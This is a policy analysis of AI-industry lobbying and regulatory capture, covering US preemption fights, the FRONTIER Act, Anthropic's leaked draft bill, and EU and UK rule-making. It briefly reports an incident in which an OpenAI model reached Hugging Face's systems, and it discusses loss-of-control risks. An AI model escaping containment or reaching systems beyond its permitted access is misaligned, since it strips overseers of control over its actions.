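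State officials were defending their own powers, and the music business had a strong ally in Blackburn. These were organised groups with access to senators, so their success doesn't show that the wider public can easily beat the industry. A proposal that harmed only scattered individuals might have met much less resistance.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that large technology companies would keep seeking freedom from state rules. Later that year, their allies in Congress tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it failed. The institute added that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so its supporters would have to offer Democrats something in return.

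### The executive order and the search for a deal

President Trump's December 2025 order gave the industry part of what Congress had refused. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. David Sacks, whose investments had already raised questions about his motives, helped shape the order.

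The order couldn't repeal any state law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, explains that lawsuits challenge one law at a time and that the plaintiff has to prove each one unconstitutional. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on a suit brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the foundation expected the department to have more trouble in cases it brought alone. The administration's legal campaign therefore depended partly on a developer being willing to sue. Colorado's legislature effectively killed the law xAI had challenged by passing a replacement.

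In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress and asked it to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

A bipartisan draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, a much shorter period than the moratorium (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models during that time. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic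 risks.

The three-year period had a precedent in a model bill that Dean Ball published in 2025, after leaving the White House. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined disclosure by frontier developers with a national "learning period" of the same length. Obernolte and Trahan may have borrowed the idea or arrived at the same compromise independently.

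The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all criticised the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked its attention to loss of control but told ArcaMax that the draft didn't justify taking powers from the states. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

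Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of companies, and those in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
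| Large | Also had over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, register, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also had over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The spending test changes which companies face the heavier duties. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would have avoided the June draft's duties for large developers, but it falls into the bill's second tier. A software company that earned $600 million a year and spent $300 million on AI over three years would not fall into that tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill would spare startups, which is broadly true except for those with a billion dollars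 to spend on AI.

The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while a licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The verifier must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back an unfavorable one. The public gets a redacted copy, and officials can review redactions that seem too broad.

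A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Verifiers would be almost completely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing their licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

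These rules are stricter than SB 53, which requires no audits, allows more time to report most incidents and has a narrower rule on stolen weights. If industry lobbying shaped the federal bill, it didn't reproduce all of the industry's victories in California, but one did carry over. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident", the narrower wording that trade groups had wanted in SB 53.

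In return for these duties, developers would get a national standard. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets of the bill's preemption clause. States couldn't add their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. They could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal law. The preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but the summary gives no end date for it.

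The Center for American Progress prefers the model of the Clean Air Act, in which the federal government sets a minimum and states may go further. The FRONTIER Act would make the federal rules the maximum as well on the subjects it covers. Federal officials could strengthen the requirements for safety frameworks, but they could only raise the computing and revenue thresholds, not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act again to cover them.

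### Support for the bill and its status

The sponsors don't mention companies in their account of who influenced the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the June draft. Politicians have reason to publicly thank researchers rather than lobbyists, so the omission is weak evidence that companies had no part in the changes.

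The FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections that were included in a subtitle of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The sponsors may have planned to put them in another bill, since they describe the FRONTIER Act as part of a broader framework. A company letter asking for the protections to be removed would be evidence of industry influence.

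The bill also had support from outside the safety movement. King, a researcher at the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal to date because verifiers could update their methods without a new law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier, stricter proposal, made in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations hired by the developers would do most of the checking.

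The larger developers' positions on the FRONTIER Act are less clear than their support for preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) pictures OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, on a panel with Obernolte, but appearing with a sponsor doesn't show which clauses OpenAI wanted. Comments or proposed amendments from each company would show which clauses it wanted.

In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing models. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, links this to the incident in which an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer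 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the main argument to be over whether states may set stricter rules than the federal ones.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had set out its policies publicly in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that political institutions were moving too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, but the leaked draft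 drew nearly the opposite accusation.

The comparison below uses the accounts of the draft in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | Same figures |
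| Causes covered | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, or escape from control | Bioweapons, cyberattacks or escape from control |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary, by order | Federal court, after Commerce petitions it |
| Role of the courts | Review the order afterwards | Decide every question first, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
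| Other federal bodies | Can't restrict a model on the same grounds | Can't suspend a model |
| Evaluators | Largest developers need a licensed verifier | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Payment by developers | Auditors' pay can't depend on the result | Evaluators' pay can't depend on the result |
| Warning of an imminent catastrophe | Verifier tells Commerce within 72 hours | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours |
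| Later standards | Commerce sets and updates them | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws | Overrides rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft applies to both bills. They have the same harm thresholds, override mostly the same state laws and let developers pay for their own audits. They differ most on who can stop a dangerous model and who decides whether an evaluator is competent.

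Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after making a preliminary finding. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The model would normally stay blocked during the dispute.

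Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill had made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to restrict a model than it is under existing law.

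Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". For example, if a thorough assessment cost $5 million, a superficial one cost $1 million, and both satisfied the law, a company could save $4 million by choosing the superficial one. The FRONTIER Act leaves this incentive in place because developers still choose their verifiers, but a superficial verifier could lose its licence.

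Hashim also criticised the ban on updating standards. If Congress overrode state laws and Commerce couldn't write new rules, a weakness in the law would remain until Congress passed another law. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

### Anthropic's explanations

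Anthropic told Bloomberg (*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026) that the draft represented the proposals in its public framework. The two documents seem to differ on evaluators. The Decoder reports that the June framework called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from choosing a lenient one. An evaluator's fee may not have counted as a financial tie, since developers were to hire their evaluators under the framework. But under the draft, evaluators certify themselves and Commerce can't set standards, which leaves little room for such a system.

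Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Some of Amodei's newer ideas, such as slowing the pace of AI development, weren't ready for legislation.

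Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. The draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability under state common law to the states. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to support any bill that didn't constrain state or federal regulation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Commerce should be unable to set standards.

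Cimino defended the court's role as a safeguard against abuse and compared it with emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to block a dangerous model first and argue about it later, because some AI catastrophes would be irreversible.

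Anthropic had recently experienced what it wanted to prevent. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the export controls of June 2026 had in practice forced the company to withdraw public access to its Fable model, and amounted to a licensing system without a law behind it. Requiring the government to convince a judge would protect a developer that had done nothing wrong from a hostile president, but it would also protect one whose model really was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with both cases by letting the government act quickly and making it defend the order soon afterwards.

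Cimino said Anthropic had taken the harm thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. A concession in one state can spread this way, because once a figure is in a statute, a company can present it as the accepted standard, even if legislators settled on it to get a bill passed.

In early December, however, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He hadn't read it himself. He admitted that its preemption language was too broad, said the company's position on regulation hadn't changed, and promised to take part in lobbying personally.

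His account agrees with Cimino's about the request from Congress but fits less well with the company's first statement, which presented the draft as a faithful version of its framework. The staff may have exceeded their instructions, or Amodei may have distanced himself from a document that had become embarrassing. Either way, Anthropic is responsible for what its lobbyists gave to Congress in its name. Emails between the congressional offices and Anthropic would show how much text the offices had requested.

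By then, Amodei (2026) had proposed more demanding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI self-improvement and frontier development. The draft bill did not address pacing. The new proposal is evidence of what Anthropic is willing to support in public, but the text it next gives to congressional offices will be better evidence of what it is asking for.

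### Is it capture when a company drafts a bill?

A company that drafts a bill for a sympathetic office gives it the kind of help Hall and Deardorff described. Few congressional aides know how a model might escape a test environment or how a developer secures its weights. Anthropic has this knowledge, and the passages Hashim praised probably drew on it. The office can reject or change the text.

A company with expertise in AI is still not a neutral authority on how much power the government should have over it. Anthropic's knowledge of its models is a good reason to consult it on containment, but a much weaker reason to accept its view that a court should decide without deferring to officials. A single draft can contain both useful expertise and an attempt to weaken oversight, so legislators should judge each clause separately.

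The draft isn't capture by Carpenter's standard, since Congress hasn't adopted it. Anthropic's action is clear, and its June framework is a useful measure of the public interest because the company wrote it. If Congress enacted self-certification at Anthropic's request, a critic could point out that the company had warned against letting developers shop for lenient evaluators. Anthropic could answer that the framework had been impractical, but it would have to explain what had changed.

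These clauses give little support to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals. Self-certified audits would cost smaller developers less than licensed ones, and every developer would benefit from a higher legal barrier to blocking a model. The draft looks more like a company's attempt to limit the government's power over it, which would be corrosive capture if it succeeded. Amodei's proposals to slow frontier development need to be judged separately. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made them. Limiting the pace of development could protect that lead, although it would also restrict Anthropic first.

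Disclosure changes who can respond to a proposal, but not what a clause would do or why a company wants it. Ball's model bill had Ball's name on the first page, but its three-year pause on state rules would have had the same effect if Ball had sent it privately to Obernolte. Within days of the leak, outside lawyers had identified the one-sided instruction to judges and the missing standards for evaluators, and Anthropic had agreed to rewrite its preemption clause. If the draft had stayed confidential, the offices that received it might have noticed these problems, but without the critics' help.

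Federal lobbying reports wouldn't have revealed any of this. Congress could require companies to publish any bill or amendment they send to an office within, for example, two weeks. Some companies would then make their requests by phone, and smaller groups would still have fewer lawyers to write competing drafts. But a public archive would let researchers trace wording from a company's draft to a statute, as they already can with Anthropic's leaked text. If the next Congress's bills include self-certified evaluators or a court that owes no deference to the Commerce Department, the October draft will show that Anthropic asked for them first.

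## What industry influence did in the European Union and the United Kingdom

AI companies can't spend on European elections the way Leading the Future spent on American ones. France bans corporate donations to parties, Britain caps what parties and outside campaigners may spend in a general election, and a European-level party can take no more than €18,000 a year from one donor. Election money is therefore unlikely to explain any weakening of European rules. Lobbying is also easier to trace in Europe, where journalists and campaigners have used information requests to get documents that companies sent to the European Commission and national governments. In the United States, Congress is exempt from the freedom of information law, so Anthropic's draft bill became public only through a leak.

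### What companies declare in Brussels

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2025 total covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025). *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the campaign group LobbyControl, puts the figure at €73 million because it counts only the 23 biggest tech spenders. Meta declares at least €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These companies also lobby on privacy, competition and online content, so neither total measures lobbying on AI alone.

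The EU register is voluntary and often wrong. LobbyControl suspects many companies of declaring too little, but after it complained about doubtful entries from all industries in 2025, registrants cut or withdrew €45.3 million from their declarations and added only €2.5 million.

### OpenAI and the "high-risk" label

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. A system that sorted job applicants or marked exams would be "high-risk", and its provider would have to meet requirements on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. General-purpose models were hard to fit into this scheme, because the same model can sort job applicants or write a poem.

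OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo (2023) obtained and published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted to exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

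The European Parliament's position of June 2023 left out the amendment, did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and set a separate, shorter list of duties for "foundation models". Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views.

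OpenAI may not have caused these changes, since Microsoft, Google and some legislators wanted much the same thing. When Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 that systems like ChatGPT should be classed as high-risk, the conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities that "are not risky at all". Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month that year, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

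There is also a fair argument for regulating uses, since most uses of a chatbot are harmless. But if the law regulates only uses, a small company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-3 is responsible for flaws that only OpenAI can see or fix. OpenAI's private requests seem inconsistent with its public ones. In May 2023, the month Altman asked the US Senate for licensing, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

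### France, Germany and Italy against rules for models

After June 2023, Parliament, the Commission and the national governments negotiated the final text of the AI Act in private. Companies sent governments detailed rewrites. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and exempt models that a company hadn't put on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table that imitated the negotiators' working document, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column where the agreed text would go. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had recorded by that autumn, 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society groups.

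In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed dropping binding duties on foundation models in favour of what they called "mandatory self-regulation". Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* describes a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets on their models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. The two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

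| Subject | The three governments' proposal | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| What the law regulates | Uses of general-purpose systems | Uses and the models themselves |
| Most models | Data sheets under a code of conduct | Binding duties on documentation, copyright and a summary of training data, with some exemptions for open models |
| Most capable models | Same code | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
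| Penalties | None at first | Fines for breaking the rules |

The three governments lost the main argument, but the Act was weaker than Parliament's version. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says the deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. It also says GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold for the heavier duties. Mistral, the French developer that had fought hardest for looser rules, was below that threshold, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final law "perfectly manageable".

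### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. While in office he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. The chairman of a parliamentary inquiry said that O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, through his consulting company, and advised it on public affairs until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). In 2023 O helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against the draft AI Act, and wrote that the Act's rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models.

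O's change of position is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than most of the American cases, because David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan seem to have wanted light regulation before they took their posts. But ChatGPT appeared between O's two statements, and many politicians who had never owned shares in an AI company also began to worry that Europe was falling behind. In 2026 O told the inquiry under oath that regulation always comes too late and that Europe can defend its values only if it has companies that can compete with American ones.

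France's transparency authority had banned O for three years from lobbying his former colleagues in government or owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a report that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million. Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said in parliament that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position on the Act (PYMNTS). Digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot denied the allegations and said preventing conflicts of interest was the transparency authority's job (Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*). The authority confirmed in 2024 that it had opened a file on O (Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024)).

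There is good evidence that French startups had influence. After a dinner with President Macron, Stanislas Polu, the founder of another AI company, wrote that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" act on it the next. In Germany, the developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobbying papers for regulating applications but not models, and the German government took up this argument.

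Both governments had their own reasons to listen to industry, however, since a minister who wants a national success story is easily persuaded to protect one. In April 2023, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage.

The argument for protecting a European champion looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied on the Act. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Mistral also needed computing power and had its own reasons to oppose the rules, so the overlap doesn't show that it was a front. Even so, the overlap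 means a government can't assume that a concession to a European startup will benefit only Europeans.

### How the Code of Practice changed between drafts

The Act left many details of developers' duties to a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts began drafting it in September 2024 in four working groups, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Regulators assume that a company that follows the Code meets the matching requirements of the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

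Model developers had better access than other participants, though there were fewer of them. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that developers had their own workshops with the working groups' chairs, and that sources said other participants never got the minutes. Civil society groups attended crowded online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions in advance, other participants voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

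Separate meetings with developers make some sense, since developers know which tests are practical and may not discuss security weaknesses in front of 1,000 people. But these reasons don't explain why civil society had to wait until the end for a workshop. Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission also gave a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting.

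One change between the second and third drafts can be traced to a request from Google and Microsoft. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The two companies asked in identical wording for that assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The third draft also replaced some firm copyright duties with "reasonable efforts". In March 2025 members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission with "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

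By Carpenter's standard, this is one of the stronger European cases for capture. The companies asked for a specific change, they got it, and people who had helped write the law said it went against the law's purpose. But the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. A neutral lawyer might have made the same edit. The drafters' notes could show whether they were considering this argument before the companies submitted their papers.

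The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

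Meta's refusal to sign suggests that developers didn't get everything they wanted. But unlike a law, which a legislature can pass over companies' objections, the voluntary Code needed their signatures, and this gave them a lot of bargaining power. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters would offer "enough to get them to sign".

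### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026. Separate proposals on data protection were still before the legislature that month, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

| Subject | AI Act before | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Duties from August 2026 | December 2027 |
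| High-risk AI inside products | Later than stand-alone systems | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Sensitive personal data used to find and correct bias | Allowed in narrow cases | Allowed more widely |
| Banned practices | Original list | Two additions, including explicit deepfakes |
| AI Office | Enforces duties on general-purpose models | Larger enforcement role |

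Many companies had asked for a delay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted at least 12 months between the publication of technical standards and the start of the duties. DigitalEurope, another trade association, made almost the same request, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. Among European companies, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy signed a call for a pause in July 2025, as did the founders of Mistral and the software company Personio (BeBeez).

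The Commission refused that month. In late October it still said it had no plans to "stop the clock", though it was considering some relief for companies (Euronews, 2025). It proposed the delay three weeks later. Its main reason was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). This is a serious problem because a hospital supplier, for example, can't easily prove that its software is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy.

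Large technology companies also have a strong position in the bodies that write those standards. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that these companies often supply the editors and pay for consultants who don't have to name their clients. If companies had slowed the work and then used the missing standards to ask for a delay, that would be corrosive capture. No evidence has emerged that they did, and standards committees can miss deadlines without interference.

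Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with industry requests and finds many matches. The most worrying match is on registration. Under the Act, a company can decide for itself that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system in a public database. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration, and the Commission proposed dropping it for systems exempted this way, which would have left outsiders with no list of the exemptions to check. The comparison covers only the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and governments amended before it became law.

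The Commission had also mostly consulted business. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees at five of the Commission's "reality check" workshops. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) describes simplification as deregulation that is likely to benefit business.

Frontier developers gained less from the AI part of the package than this suggests. It delayed duties on particular uses of AI, which fall largely on companies that sell recruitment software, medical devices or credit scoring, but it did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or their enforcement. Frontier developers still benefit if their customers can use AI in hiring for another 16 months without the new duties, but Siemens Energy had at least as much reason as OpenAI to want the delay.

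### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain has had no AI act for industry to weaken. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme that July but did not list a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. By the following summer ministers were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and had delayed it until at least 2026.

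Meanwhile the UK government made deals with the companies it had planned to regulate. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and one with OpenAI in July. Both covered the use of AI in public services, and neither was legally binding. A government that hopes a company will improve its schools and courts and invest in its economy has a reason to avoid new laws that company opposes. But ministers wanted economic growth before they met OpenAI, so the deals may have followed from the government's priorities rather than shaped them.

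The published records of British ministers' meetings don't settle whether a company asked a minister to delay a bill. Departments list meetings with outside organisations every quarter, but they give only the organisation's name and a few words about the purpose, such as "to discuss AI". Kyle met Altman in the spring of 2025, a few months before they signed the memorandum. Researchers have no British equivalent of OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act or the dated letters on California's SB 1047, and they can't compare drafts because the government never published a bill.

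A dispute over copyright is a plausible reason for part of the delay. In 2025, musicians, authors and newspapers fought government plans to let developers train models on their work, and ministers had reason to avoid a bill that would reopen the argument. If so, opponents of the AI industry helped to delay a law that would have restrained it.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has spoken more strongly about the dangers of AI than about legislation. On 30 November 2026 he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee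 called for a bill in September. Developers would probably prefer a compact to a statute, but nothing public shows that they suggested the compact.

### Companies, champions, competitiveness or Washington?

The wish for national champions explains the November 2023 proposal fairly well, since France and Germany each had a promising developer and fought for rules that suited that company. The same wish explains Italy's support less well, because Italy had no company of similar standing. It explains little about Britain, whose best-known laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google.

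People outside the industry also feared that Europe was falling behind. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister advising the Commission, named the AI Act among the laws holding back Europe's economy. Meta launched a campaign called "EU needs AI" less than two weeks later, so in this case the company was following a politician. *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, an essay from the French think tank IRIS, argues that complicated rules may end up helping the largest American companies. Someone who believes that could support simpler rules to weaken Big Tech. But the companies' lobbyists also appealed to the fear of falling behind, and an official who repeats the argument may have heard it from Draghi, from Meta or from both.

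Pressure from Washington began before Trump returned to office and became much heavier under him. In August 2023 the Biden administration sent European negotiators suggested edits, including one that would have required outside experts to be only "sufficiently" independent. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs over European taxes and fines on American technology companies. That April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The Mission also used the letter to push for a pause to the Act. In March 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine on Google under a competition law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

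Pressure from the American government on the EU is partly industry pressure. Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that the company would ask Trump for help whenever it felt European rules discriminated against it. If a European official then gives way to a tariff threat, Meta gets what it wanted, but the official isn't captured in the ordinary sense because they may disagree with everything Meta says. An EU lobbying register won't record the company's request if it was made in Washington.

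Direct lobbying best explains particular wording, such as the demotion of discrimination in the Code. It explains less well the general turn towards lighter rules, which politicians had several other reasons to want. The Omnibus is the hardest case because all of these pressures, along with the missing standards, pushed towards the same outcome. The most useful evidence would be the Commission's internal notes from the three weeks before 19 November 2025, which might show what changed between its last denial and its proposal to delay. Researchers can request them under the same rules that were used to obtain OpenAI's white paper.
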